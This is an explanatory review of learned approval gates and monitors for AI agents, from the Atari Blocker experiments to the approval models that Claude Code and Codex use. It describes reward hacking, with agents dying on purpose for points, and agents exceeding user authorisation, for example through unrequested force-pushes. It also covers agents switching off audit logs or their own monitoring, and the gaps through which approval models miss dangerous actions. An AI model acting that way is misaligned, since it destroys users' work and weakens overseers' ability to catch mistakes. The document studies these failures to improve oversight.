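Saunders and colleagues ran an early test of a learned gate with the Blocker, a network they trained to imitate a person who blocked catastrophic moves in three Atari games. Losing an Atari game harms nobody, so they had to define what counted as a catastrophe. They chose moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting one's own defensive barriers in Space Invaders, and losing a life on the first level in Road Runner. The player could avoid all of these at the last moment, so the overseer didn't need to be good at the games. Without oversight, the agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game.

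In Pong, the Blocker also prevented every catastrophe by agents that had played no part in its training, including one that tried to enter the forbidden area because the researchers had previously rewarded it for doing so. This was probably because the forbidden moves were so easy to recognise.

Road Runner was harder. The player has to run away from the Coyote, but dying at the right moment lets the agent repeat part of the first level, where it earns more points than on the second. Agents therefore learn to die on purpose. An early version of the Blocker kept deaths rare at first, but after 16 million frames the death rate rose almost to that of an agent without oversight. The agent had learned to run along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait there for the Coyote. Saunders and colleagues presume that the Blocker failed there because the position looked different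 from the others. An even earlier version had failed on different examples. The agent was optimizing only for points, and random exploration was enough to find the cases where the Blocker failed.

The researchers then checked the 20,000 training frames, spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels, and retrained the Blocker. The average death rate fell from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame. Wrong labels had therefore caused much of the failure, but the experiment doesn't show how much was due to poor extrapolation. Even the improved rate would mean about 10,000 deaths in 100 million frames.

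Without a Blocker, a large penalty for catastrophes reduced them but never stopped them. In Pong, the researchers traced this to forgetting. After an agent had mastered the game, the probability it gave to a catastrophic move still varied between one in a billion and 0.3. The Blocker therefore had to stay in place permanently.

Saunders and colleagues also estimated how much human time the method needs:

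time per label × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed.

In Pong, collecting the training set took 0.8 seconds per observation × 166 observations per catastrophe × 120 catastrophes, or a little over four hours. If the agent had already learned to avoid catastrophes and attempted one only every 100,000 observations, collecting the same set would have taken about 110 days. Approval logs have the same problem. A competent agent rarely proposes something terrible, so the overseer rarely gets a chance to reject it, and the worst actions remain novel to the predictor.

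*Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning* (Kenton, Filos and colleagues, 2019) directly measured whether failures were harmless or harmful. Agents moved around a small grid with one goal square and one lava square. Running out of time counted as an acceptable failure, and touching lava counted as a catastrophe. When agents that had performed perfectly on the training layouts failed to reach the goal on new ones, they often touched the lava rather than running out of time.

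The researchers then added a blocker trained to recognise catastrophic moves. If it rejected a move, the agent tried its next choice, and if it rejected every move, the game ended. The blocker reduced catastrophes on new layouts, but with more than 100 training layouts, agents reached the goal less often with it than without it, possibly because it was too cautious. It evidently replaced some harmful failures with harmless ones, but also stopped agents that would have succeeded. These agents were maximising rewards, so the results are better evidence about learned gates than about approval-directed agents.

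Kenton and colleagues also tested agents in CoinRun, a game about jumping over lava. They combined the decisions of five agents instead of adding a blocker, which didn't significantly reduce the number of falls. They suspect the game is harder because the fatal move comes several steps before the fall, and nothing can save the agent once it is in mid-air. A gate that recognises only the last move before a disaster would have the same problem.

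In *Look Before You Leap* (2021), an agent uses a learned simulation to predict its next several steps, and a group of blockers checks whether any of them is unsafe. To reduce human labelling, *Improving Safety in Reinforcement Learning Using Model-Based Architectures and Human Intervention* (2019) generates the blocker's training examples with an agent that plans using a learned simulation. Both methods could help with actions whose harm comes later, but the simulation also has to extrapolate in new situations.

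### When retraining can absorb the mistakes

Christiano expected people to notice an agent's poor work and fix it by trial and error. His later essay *Low-stakes alignment* defines the conditions for this more precisely. Stakes are low if a small number of decisions never matters much. In that case, he argues, developers don't need to prepare for differences between past and future decisions. The agent may behave badly for a while in new situations, but retraining on the new data will change its behaviour before anything irreversible happens.

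Let ρ be the most value that can depend on a single decision, k the number of decisions before new data can affect the agent, and T the total number of decisions. Christiano's target is a total loss, compared with an agent that always behaves as intended, of at most the order of

ρk√T.

The average loss per decision then shrinks in proportion to 1/√T. Suppose k is 100. If a bad decision wastes at most a minute, ρk is 100 minutes, which is tolerable for a useful agent. If a single decision can destroy a year's work, ρk is 100 years of work, and the bound is no longer reassuring. The mathematics behind this target applies to convex losses, which are bowl-shaped. Neural networks have more complicated losses, and Christiano argues informally that the result should be similar for them. He also assumes that developers can measure how good each decision is.

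In the disk example, the developer can reduce ρ by having the computer save a snapshot before each clean-up. If the backup is deleted, she then loses only the time it takes to restore it. But some actions cannot be undone, such as emailing a customer list to the wrong person.

Christiano warns that low stakes don't guarantee safety if people can't tell what an AI system is doing. A situation can get worse through thousands of small changes that no one understands. Retraining corrects only the mistakes that show up in the new ratings.

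### Do small errors correct themselves?

Christiano also argues that an agent with small errors will help people correct them. In *Corrigibility* (2017), he calls an agent corrigible if it helps its overseers find and fix mistakes, keeps them informed and leaves them in control. Even an agent with a rough idea of what its overseer wants can predict that she would like that idea to be more accurate, so it will help her improve it. He calls this a broad basin of attraction: agents that start close enough to the intended behaviour tend to move closer. He applies the same idea to successive AI systems.

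The argument relies on a few predictions being easy. An agent doesn't need to know much about people to predict that they want a robot to switch off when they press the off button, or that they don't want it to lie to them. An approval-directed agent should therefore expect a low rating for disabling its off button. Christiano thinks that smarter agents will make such predictions more reliably.

Christiano says his discussion in *Corrigibility* mostly applies on the training distribution and sets aside whether the predictor is robust to novel actions. He considers adversarial training, in which developers look for inputs that make a model fail and train it on them, the most plausible solution. He also grants that corrigibility learned from data isn't adequate protection against failures of robustness.

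In the disk example, the predictor may correctly predict that the developer disapproves of interference with her ability to correct the agent, but fail to classify switching off the audit log as interference. The agent may then remove a record that could have helped her discover its later mistakes.

Gillen (2025), in *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*, makes a broader objection. Developers improve AI systems by observing failures, understanding them and fixing them. Gillen compares this to building a cargo ship that has to survive ocean storms after ten years of wear, when the builders can test it only on a lake. They will soon fix the leaks and other problems that appear there. The remaining problems won't appear in lake tests, so the builders will have no more failures to learn from and will need a theory of how the ocean differs from the lake.

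The ocean in this analogy is an AI system that has carried out large research projects, learned from them and helped redesign itself. Gillen thinks developers understand too little about how training affects behaviour in such conditions. When they see bad behaviour, they can add examples of it to the training data until it disappears, but they don't know whether they have removed the cause or only taught the system to pass the test.

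Several of the hidden flaws Gillen lists concern an imagined overseer. If a system becomes more intelligent but its model of the overseer doesn't become more detailed, the imagined overseer may be easy to fool and unable to judge complicated situations. A system that consults this model only when it thinks the overseer knows more than it does may eventually stop consulting the model. A very detailed model could also be dangerous, because the system could avoid whatever the overseer would notice while still doing things she wouldn't approve of on reflection. Gillen takes these examples from human psychology and admits they are speculative.

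One commenter asked why there couldn't be a middle ground in which the AI system reports new problems as it encounters them. Gillen agreed that this was possible for gradual changes but thought that many changes would be too sudden. He argued that people usually stop endorsing a habit as soon as they think about it properly. The commenter replied that people often take a long time to change a habit and that many lose their religion in stages. Gillen accepted the comparison with religion and agreed that people watching such a process can sometimes intervene.

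Another commenter argued that a system which treats corrections as evidence would never lose the ability to learn. If it received evidence that its beliefs made a billion to one unlikely, it should look for a new explanation instead of assuming a coincidence. Gillen replied that such a system stops deferring to people after enough updates, because it eventually thinks it knows what they want better than they do. The commenter considered that acceptable in a system that reasons well, and the exchange ended without agreement. The commenter's argument applies to an approval predictor only if the predictor receives evidence of its mistake. If the agent deletes data that nobody looks for until months later, the predictor can't learn from the mistake until then.

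Gillen concludes that relying on this basin is "near guaranteed to fail" for very capable systems. He bases this on a list of possible flaws and rough guesses about their likelihood, a method he acknowledges could exaggerate the risk. The conclusion doesn't carry over directly to today's coding agents, because they meet new tools and settings in smaller steps and developers can collect ratings after each one. His point about removing symptoms is more immediately relevant, since successive versions of the Blocker in Road Runner failed in different ways.

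*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) tries to make agents accept corrections without relying on a basin. The agent predicts how much reward each action would bring if it could prevent changes to its goal at no cost, then chooses the action with the highest predicted reward, one step at a time. Resisting a change can't increase that prediction, so the agent has no reason to resist. Hudson reports that this produced corrigible behaviour in simple grid worlds and in language models that received the goal as part of their prompt. The method helps ensure that people can correct an agent, but they still have to discover what needs correcting.

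### When the stand-in and the overseer disagree

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, returned to approval-directed agents in 2026. He rejects the methods Christiano later developed for building them, but thinks the basic idea may be worth saving. One problem he calls unsolved is what happens when the learned substitute for the overseer disagrees with the real overseer, and he says he doesn't know whether it has a solution.

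His evidence that the idea could work comes from human pride. Someone who admires an honest friend may refuse to deceive them, even if the deception would succeed, because he imagines how the friend would judge the plan. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes (2026) explores the limits of this comparison through a dialogue between an optimist and a pessimist. The optimist points out that people can be guided by the imagined approval of a cartoon character, whom they obviously can't manipulate. The pessimist replies that imagined approval needs regular contact with real people, and that people without it, or with unchecked power over others, often come to behave badly. The pessimist also dismisses the basin of attraction as wishful thinking. Byrnes doesn't endorse everything either character says, but he considers corrigibility a worse and harder target than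 an AI that seeks the truth and is willing to disagree with people.

Byrnes also describes a dilemma about whether to keep updating what a system has learned to regard as good or bad. If developers keep training it on new labels, changes such as new technology will eventually create situations where the labels no longer match what the developers intended. If they stop, the old lessons gradually lose their meaning as the world and the system's understanding of it change. He finds both options unsatisfactory but leans towards continuing to update.

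Suppose the developer's company starts using storage software that deletes a file from the cloud whenever she deletes it from her laptop. A predictor that she trained before the change and never updated will still approve deleting the laptop's copy of a backup, as it did when the cloud copy would have survived. If she keeps rating actions, the predictor can learn about the new software, but at first she may not know that the cloud copy is deleted too, and she could approve the same mistake herself.

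## How do the approval models used with coding agents go wrong?

Christiano wrote about agents that nobody had built yet, but many developers now let an approval model decide which commands their coding agent may run. The two best-documented systems are auto mode, which Anthropic released for Claude Code in March 2026, and Auto-review, which OpenAI released for Codex a month later. In both, a language model receives a written policy and judges whether a proposed action fits the policy and the user's wishes. Neither is a network fitted to a log of past approvals, so their mistakes are evidence about predicting approval in general but don't show how a predictor trained on ratings extrapolates.

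### What the two systems review

Much of what Claude Code does never reaches the approval model. Anthropic lets the agent read files and edit those in the project folder without review, since users can inspect and undo the edits with version control. Most other actions, including shell commands and web requests, go to the approval model unless a rule already allows or blocks them. The model receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools. Anthropic left out the explanations so the agent can't argue its way past the review, and left out the tool output because it may contain hostile instructions.

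The approval model, which is told to err towards blocking, first gives a one-word verdict. If the verdict is to block, the model processes the same input again, reasoning step by step, and the second verdict replaces the first. After a refusal, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way instead of working around the block. After three refusals in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

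Auto-review covers fewer actions because Codex works inside a sandbox, and a second Codex agent reviews only requests to go beyond it, such as reaching the network or writing to an outside folder. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the reviewer receives a condensed transcript with tool outputs and the first agent's visible messages, but not its hidden reasoning. The reviewer can also look things up but rarely does. Refusals work much as in auto mode, and Codex interrupts the agent after three refusals in a row or ten in the last 50 reviews. Trębacz and colleagues report that the agent finds an acceptable alternative after more than half of refusals.

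Auto mode's approval model isn't given tool outputs. If the agent proposes to cancel job abc123 and the user never mentioned that ID, the model can't distinguish an ID the agent looked up from one it invented.

### The companies' own error rates

Both companies tested their systems on real traffic, to measure how often the systems interfere with users' work, and on dangerous actions, to measure how many the systems allow. An "overeager" agent here is one that tries to help but goes beyond what the user authorised.

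| Test | Actions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, real traffic | 10,000 actions from employees' sessions | 0.4% false refusals |
| Anthropic, real overeager actions | 52 actions that an employee had refused or that someone had flagged afterwards | 17% false approvals |
| Anthropic, synthetic data leaks | 1,000 generated attempts to send data out | 5.7% false approvals |
| OpenAI, real traffic | A sample of requests to leave the sandbox, compared with users' approvals | 99.1% approved |
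| OpenAI, synthetic overeager actions | Generated cases of unintended data transfer, weakened security and irreversible operations | 90.3% refused, so 9.7% false approvals |

The 17% is based on only 52 actions, so a rough 95% interval runs from 9% to 30%. OpenAI's 9.7% falls inside that interval and comes from different, artificial cases, so the figures don't show that either system is safer. The 99.1% measures agreement with users, some of whom may have approved commands they should have refused.

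In Anthropic's published results, the quick first verdict alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of real traffic and missed 6.6% of the overeager actions. Adding the second verdict cut the first rate to 0.4% but raised the second to 17%. So in roughly one overeager case in ten, the model flagged the action at first and allowed it after reasoning about it.

Because dangerous actions are rare, most of auto mode's refusals could be mistaken at these rates. Suppose one action in 1,000 is overeager. Out of 100,000 actions, auto mode would block 83 of the 100 overeager ones and about 400 acceptable ones, so about five out of six refusals would be mistaken. The other 17 overeager actions would run.

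### Reading too much into consent

When Anthropic examined the misses, it found that the approval model had usually recognized the danger, such as a force-push or a deletion, but wrongly treated something the user had said or approved earlier as permission for that command. In one example, a user asked the agent to "clean up the PR", and the model took this as consent to a force-push.

A pull request, or PR, is a set of changes that a developer submits for colleagues to review. Cleaning one up could mean deleting leftover debugging code, rewriting the description, or combining several small commits (saved changes) into one. Combining commits already on the server rewrites the branch's history, and the server normally rejects an upload that does this. A force-push overrides the rejection and replaces the server's version of the branch with the agent's. If a colleague has added commits that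 the agent never downloaded, the force-push removes them from the branch.

Suppose there is a 60% chance that the developer wants the history rewritten and, independently, a 90% chance that the branch contains nobody else's new work. She would accept the force-push only if both are true, so the probability that she would accept it is 0.54. An approval model that scores only whether the command serves the request might estimate 0.96, which is 0.42 too high. If losing a colleague's work is 20 times as bad as a tidy PR is good, the threshold for allowing the command, L/(b + L), is 20/21, or about 0.95. The model's estimate is just above this threshold, so a command that should clearly be blocked is allowed.

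This is optimistic extrapolation of consent. A request, like a past rating, is evidence that the user would accept a certain range of actions, and the approval model extends that evidence to an action outside the range. A force-push can be part of cleaning up a PR, but its risks are very different from those of the rest of the cleanup. In Anthropic's other example, the user had approved a similar action earlier, and the model treated that single approval as a general one. Approving the deletion of the last backup in the disk example would be the same mistake.

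The 17% alone doesn't show that the model is biased towards approval. Every action in that test should have been blocked, so false approvals were the only possible errors. What the model relied on when it erred is better evidence. Anthropic also tried a version that received the agent's actions without the user's messages. That version had the lowest rate of false approvals, but it also blocked actions that users had plainly asked for, so Anthropic kept the messages.

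The rules already covered this kind of mistake. Anthropic had instructed the model to treat anything the agent chose on its own as unauthorised until the user said otherwise, and not to take "clean up my branches" as permission for a mass deletion. But the model still had to judge what each message authorised. Anthropic tried rewording the instructions and found no version that did more good than harm.

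Anthropic's current documentation, *Choose a permission mode*, sets strict terms for consent. Auto mode blocks force-pushes by default, and a user who wants one has to name the action and whatever makes it dangerous, such as the branch. "You can force-push" isn't enough. An approval covers one action unless the user says it is a standing one. OpenAI has a similar rule. When a user overrides a refusal, the override covers one retry of that exact action, and the reviewer may still refuse. Such rules narrow what an approval can cover, but users who meant to give broad approval have to repeat themselves.

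Agents can also misread consent. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes two agents that took routine instructions as permission to weaken safety monitoring.

### Tests with vague requests

If misread consent is the main weakness, auto mode should do worse when requests are vague. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this in April with 128 requests for routine work on software systems. Each request made the user's aim clear but left open the exact target, how far the effects could reach, or how risky the action was. The agent responded with 253 actions that changed something, and the researchers compared auto mode's decisions on them with their own answer key.

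Auto mode let through 81.0% of the actions it should have stopped, partly because 36.8% of all actions were edits inside the project folder, which never reach the approval model. The rate of false approvals was 92.9% in clean-up tasks, where, if the usual command-line tool wasn't available, agents often edited files that record a system's state. A better predictor wouldn't fix this gap in what the system reviews.

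The approval model did judge the other 160 actions. It blocked 29.7% of those it should have blocked and 31.9% of the acceptable ones, so its verdicts on these actions were no better than chance. Stricter instructions would not have been enough, because they would mostly have added false refusals.

Ji and colleagues don't think their result contradicts Anthropic's 17%, because they chose a different and harder workload. Their figures also describe the system as it was in April. But vague requests are common in real work, and an agent that has to fill in the details is more likely to propose something the user never considered.

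### When the text doesn't reveal the danger

An approval model can also go wrong when the request is clear. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to remove old build files and recompile. The agent proposes "make clean && make", where a file in the project defines what "clean" does. It deletes the build folder in one project but the source code and its history in another. This is a familiar action in a new context, like clearing the cache on the team's shared drive in the disk example.

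The researchers built 102 dangerous tasks in which the user asked the agent to run a tool that secretly deleted or overwrote a protected file. Each task had a safe twin with the same request and command but a harmless tool. An approval model that receives only the request and the command gets the same input for both tasks. If it always gives the same verdict on the same input, it will be wrong about exactly one of them, and making it stricter can only change which one.

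Without any approval system, 71.6% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm. Auto mode reduced this to 62.7% and blocked 3.9% of the safe twins. The researchers ran auto mode with an OpenAI model as the classifier and GLM-5.3-Flash as the agent, so these are not the error rates of Anthropic's shipped product. Their own approval model, when given the whole conversation, reduced harm to 17.6% but blocked 61.8% of the safe twins.

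They then ran each command in an isolated copy of the workspace and gave the approval model a short report of what had changed. Harm fell to 7.8%, and the model blocked only 1.0% of the safe twins. When the model had to predict the effects from the command and the files it referred to, harm fell further, to 3.9%, but the model still blocked 61.8% of the safe twins. Observing the effects, rather than predicting them, therefore allowed the model to tell the twins apart. The method works only for effects that stay inside the copy, because actions such as sending an email can't be undone. Wu, Chen and colleagues were also testing their own method against its competitors, on tasks they had built to expose this weakness.

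More ratings would not solve this problem, because the true approval A(s,a) depends on a part of the situation s that the predictor doesn't receive. The remedy is to give the predictor more of s, which Anthropic has done in a few cases. Anthropic now shows the approval model whether there is any unsaved work before a command that could discard it, and Anthropic checks whether the destination is public before an upload.

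### The comparison with people

An approval model replaces a person who clicks "approve", so its error rate should be compared with that person's. Anthropic compared the two before making auto mode the default on several plans in August 2026. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study, who knew that someone was evaluating them but not on what. Once in each session, the software replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command.

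The testers refused 143 of these commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of them, or 89%, including 800 that the testers approved. The testers refused only six of the 116 that auto mode missed, or about one in 20. They also became less careful during a session, refusing about 17% of the dangerous commands early on but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The testers worked in an environment built for the study and had no code of their own to lose, so they may have been less careful than real users. The planted commands were also clearly dangerous, so the study tested attention more than judgment about what a vague request allows. Auto mode's 89% therefore doesn't conflict with its poor results on vague requests.

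Real users do seem inattentive, however. They approve 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code, up from the 93% Anthropic reported in March. But when Claude Code asks them to approve a whole plan, they reject it 39% of the time, which suggests they are willing to object when the question seems worth reading.

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged. A language model graded the harm in each session and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. Users chose the mode themselves, so differences in users and tasks may explain some of the gap.

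### What this means for approval logs

The study of testers points to a problem with training a predictor on approval logs. Suppose 1% of the requests in a log are clearly dangerous, users refuse 13.6% of those, and they approve 97% of all requests. A predictor that fits this log perfectly gives a dangerous request a 0.86 probability of approval and any other request 0.97. A gate with a threshold of 0.8 passes both. The predictor is right about what users click, so this isn't an extrapolation error, and a larger log of the same kind would produce the same predictions.

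The log still carries some information about danger, because dangerous requests have lower approval probabilities than safe ones, and a threshold of 0.9 would separate the two groups. But a real predictor must estimate these probabilities from a limited number of examples. If a type of dangerous command appears ten times in the log, there is a 23% chance that users approved it every time. Refusals are also a poor guide to danger, because only about one in 22 would involve a dangerous request. For a command unlike any in the log, a predictor that reverts to the base rate would output 0.97.

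*Hedwig* (2026) describes a system for coding agents that learns from a user's own decisions by fitting a simple statistical classifier to them. Its developers tested it on simulated users, each with 20 past decisions. One of these users had approved 95% of requests. The system inferred that this user wanted fewer check-ins and stopped asking for approval of low-risk plans, although warning signs such as security-sensitive files still triggered a check.

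The average Claude Code user approves an even larger share of permission prompts than this permissive user did, so the same rule could relax the checks for people who have just stopped reading the prompts. Skipping plan approval could also remove the check that people seem to take most seriously, since Claude Code users reject 39% of plans.

Labels that people assign after careful thought would be better, but they are scarce. Anthropic's test set of real overeager actions has only 52 items because an agent has to attempt something dangerous in a real session and someone has to notice and record it.

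### Companies testing their own products

Most of these figures come from the companies that sell the systems. These companies chose the test actions and which results to publish. Anthropic did publish an unflattering figure of 17%, and its tests of dangerous actions have more specific problems than a conflict of interest.

The true rate of false approvals could be higher than 17%, because Anthropic used the 52 overeager actions to tune the quick first verdict and to compare designs, such as those with and without the agent's explanations. Choosing a design by its score on a set of cases inflates that score, though nobody can tell by how much without testing it on new cases. The set also leaves out any overeager actions that nobody noticed, and those may be the hardest to recognise.

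OpenAI used synthetic cases because its internal traffic contained too few dangerous situations, but these cases may be more clear-cut than those in real work. Trębacz and colleagues warn that Auto-review does not guarantee security and that testers misled it.

A retest by Apollo Research, an AI safety company that worked with Anthropic, avoids the problem of tuning on the test set. Apollo inserted harmful actions into records of real coding sessions and shared some of them with Anthropic, which improved the approval model mainly by giving it more information about its environment. Apollo then tested the improved model on cases that Anthropic had never had access to. It caught about half of the cases the earlier version had missed and missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught. Across both sets, the share missed fell from 12% to 7%. The improvement evidently carried over to new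 cases, at least to ones Apollo had designed.

Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, accepted in August that auto mode is better than asking people to approve every action. But he pointed out that 11% of the planted commands would still have got through, and he wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about resistance to hostile instructions.

### Which tests contain novel actions

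For these two systems, an action is novel if the written rules don't address it. An action can also be novel if it goes beyond anything the user asked for or approved. The tests differ a lot in how many actions of each kind they contain.

The samples of real traffic contain hardly any novel actions. Trębacz and colleagues describe the typical request to leave the sandbox as a mundane network call or a simple script. If 20 of Anthropic's 10,000 actions were novel and auto mode had wrongly blocked all of them, its false refusal rate would have risen by only 0.2 percentage points. The synthetic leaks and OpenAI's synthetic overeager cases are rare in practice, but they belong to categories that the policies name, such as sending private data to an untrusted destination. The commands planted in the study of testers probably surprised the people, but they were probably not novel for the approval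 model, since their dangers were obvious.

Anthropic's 52 real overeager actions come closer. The rules cover familiar types of action such as force-pushes and deletions, but each of these actions was novel in that it went beyond what the user had authorised. Many of the actions in the test by Ji and colleagues also exceeded the user's authorisation, and agents in that test found unusual ways to do a job. Wu, Chen and colleagues built tasks in which the context makes familiar commands dangerous.

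Auto mode did worst in the two independent tests, which contain the most novelty, but these tests also differ from Anthropic's in other ways. Ji and colleagues made the requests ambiguous, and Wu, Chen and colleagues hid the danger from the approval model. A fair test would compare familiar and novel actions that are equally dangerous, with the danger equally visible to the approval model and the user's request equally clear. None of these tests makes that comparison. OpenAI's documentation warns that Auto-review can make mistakes "especially in adversarial or unusual contexts", but it gives no error rate for unusual contexts.

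## Can the system recognise a novel action and mark it down?

If an approval predictor is less reliable in unusual contexts, the software around it could estimate how unusual each action is and lower its score accordingly. Researchers call this pessimism. The adjusted score is

Â(s,a) − k·u(s,a),

where u is an estimate of the predictor's uncertainty about the action, and k sets how much that uncertainty counts. An agent then takes the action with the highest adjusted score, or a gate compares the adjusted score with its threshold.

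The uncertainty that matters here is epistemic, meaning it comes from a lack of relevant ratings. A score of 0.5 might mean that the overseer approves such actions half the time, or that the predictor lacks relevant ratings. The value of u should be large only in the second case, but we can't tell the two cases apart from the score alone.

### The disk example with a penalty

In the worked example, clearing the build cache scores 0.80, and each novel action should score 0.30 but has an error with a standard deviation of 0.25. Suppose the software correctly sets u to 0.25 for novel actions and 0 for clearing the cache. With k = 1, a novel action then needs an error above 0.75 to outscore clearing the cache, which is three standard deviations instead of the two needed without the penalty.

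Suppose the agent also thinks of a good novel action, such as uninstalling an unused phone simulator, and the overseer would rate this action 0.95. Its predicted score has the same kind of error, so it gets the same penalty.

| k | Chance that one of 100 bad novel actions beats the cache | The same with 1,000 | Chance that the good novel action beats the cache |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | over 99.9% | 73% |
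| 1 | 13% | 74% | 34% |
| 2 | 0.3% | 3% | 8% |
| 3 | under 0.01% | 0.03% | 0.8% |

The right k grows with N, the number of actions the agent compares. Setting k to √(2 ln N), the upper bound on the average size of the largest error, keeps the top novel action's adjusted score at or below its true approval on average. This gives k = 3.0 for 100 candidates and 3.7 for 1,000. An agent that searches widely therefore needs a penalty so large that it will pass over almost every good idea it finds.

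Smith and Winkler's Bayesian correction moves a score to the best available estimate, while pessimism deliberately sets it lower. Unlike the correction, pessimism doesn't require anyone to know how good novel actions usually are, but it does require a good estimate of u. If the software gives a bad novel action a u of zero, the penalty is zero for every k.

### Disagreement between predictors

The most common way to estimate u is to train several predictors (an ensemble) on the same ratings, starting from different random weights, and measure how much they disagree. The predictors should agree where the ratings determine the answer and may disagree elsewhere.

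Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, give the example of ten reward models, where eight score a suspect response highly and two flag it. Suppose that eight of ten approval predictors likewise score switching off the audit log at 0.95, and the other two score it at 0.30. The cache still scores 0.80.

| Rule for combining the ten scores | Result | The agent's choice |
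|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.95 | Switch off the audit log |
| Mean | 0.82 | Switch off the audit log |
| Mean minus one standard deviation | 0.55 | Clear the cache |
| Minimum | 0.30 | Clear the cache |

Hahami and colleagues show that several of these rules are special cases of one formula. They replace the single score with a probability distribution over possible rewards r, and then use

−β ln E[e^(−r/β)],

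where E is the average over the distribution. One can think of an adversary who shifts probability towards the low rewards and pays a price, set by β, for moving it. When β is very large, the adversary can't afford to change anything and the result is the mean. When β is close to zero, the result is the minimum. For the audit log it is 0.78 with β = 1 and 0.46 with β = 0.1.

If the distribution is normal with mean μ and variance σ², the formula reduces to μ − σ²/(2β), the variance-penalised rule that other researchers had used without a derivation. This rule can be very inaccurate when the distribution isn't normal. With β = 0.05, it gives the audit-log action a value of 0.07, although the lowest of the ten scores is 0.30. The full formula gives 0.38.

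A Bayesian last layer can produce this distribution with one network instead of an ensemble. It treats only the final layer's weights as uncertain, which gives each action a mean and a variance in a single pass. If a predictor is built on a language model and none of the developer's ratings involved security, the weight on a security feature stays as uncertain as before training. An action that strongly activates that feature, such as switching off the audit log, then gets a large variance even though its mean is high.

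These rules work only if the estimated uncertainty matches the real uncertainty. With five ensemble members, the estimated variance is typically off by about 71%. Hahami and colleagues add that ordinary comparison data don't show how sure people were, because a preference shared by 51% of annotators gets the same label as one shared by 99%.

Early experiments were encouraging. In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues pretrained a language model five times with different random seeds, then fine-tuned each version five times on the same human comparisons. The 25 reward models were about equally accurate on ordinary test data. But when two models with different pretraining had to pick the best of 16 answers, they disagreed more than half the time.

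Comparison data don't fix an absolute level for the scores, so the lowest of five scores might come from the model that scores everything lowest. The researchers therefore added a term to the training loss that pushes the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero.

Ensembles of five reward models selected better summaries than single models did. A larger reward model rated the selected summary above the original language model's 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with an ensemble whose members shared the same pretraining, and 90% with an ensemble whose members were pretrained separately. The rule for combining scores made little difference, though the mean was usually the best or close to it, and the minimum did worse than the others overall.

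### When all the predictors agree and are wrong

Eisenstein and colleagues also trained language models against their ensembles. About 8% of the chatbot answers in the human comparisons were lists, but after training roughly half were. Summaries doubled in length, but when the goal was factual accuracy they became shorter and left out numbers, since a vague summary contains fewer errors. Every member of each ensemble scored these changes as improvements, so there was no disagreement to penalise.

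The researchers' explanation is that ensembles measure uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad answers but underestimate it far from the training data, where every member may extrapolate in the same way. In an extreme case, every member would return to a constant, as Kang, Setlur and colleagues observed in single networks. If five predictors trained on a log with 97% approval all fall back on the base rate, they all output 0.97. Their disagreement is then zero, so the actions least like those in the log receive no penalty.

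Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, worked out what disagreement can measure. Suppose predictor j makes the error c + d_j, where c is common to all J predictors and the d_j are independent of c and of each other. Then

variance of the average score's error = Var(c) + Var(d)/J,

expected disagreement = ((J − 1)/J) · Var(d).

The common error c doesn't appear in the disagreement, and adding predictors doesn't reduce c. If c has a standard deviation of 0.20 and each d_j has one of 0.15, the error of the average has a standard deviation of 0.21 with five predictors and 0.20 with a hundred. For an agent that picks the best of 100 actions, going from five predictors to a hundred lowers Afrin and Shihab's upper bound on the average overestimate only from 0.64 to 0.61.

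They also prove that no calculation on the scores can detect an error common to all the predictors. Adding any function h of the action to the true approval and subtracting it from every predictor's error leaves all the scores unchanged. If five predictors rate the deletion of the last backup between 0.93 and 0.96, the overseer's true rating might be 0.95 with no common error, or 0.05 with a common error of 0.90. Telling these cases apart requires information from outside the ensemble, such as an exact check or the overseer's own rating.

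How much error real models share is an empirical matter. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had language models judge which of two responses was better and compared their mistakes. With n judges and an average correlation ρ between their errors, the panel is worth about

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. Ten judges built from five small open models had a correlation of 0.21 and were worth about 3.5. Three much stronger judges, GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, were right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. They made the same mistake together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would, and the three were worth only 1.4.

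Using models from different companies therefore didn't make their errors independent. Mixing strong and weak models helped more, since the correlation between the two groups was only 0.07. Adding five weak judges to six strong ones doubled the effective number of judges, from 1.9 to 3.8. But a majority vote of the three strong judges alone was slightly more accurate than a majority vote of this mixture, at 93.3% against 91.5%. Hossain and colleagues didn't establish why strong models share so many errors.

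*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a similar pattern on a benchmark of legal questions. Models that answered a question wrongly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, and a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, so a rule that accepted only unanimous answers would have accepted a wrong answer on at most 1.6% of them. It would also have rejected every correct answer that even one model missed. The minimum rule has the same weakness, because one mistaken predictor is enough to block a good action.

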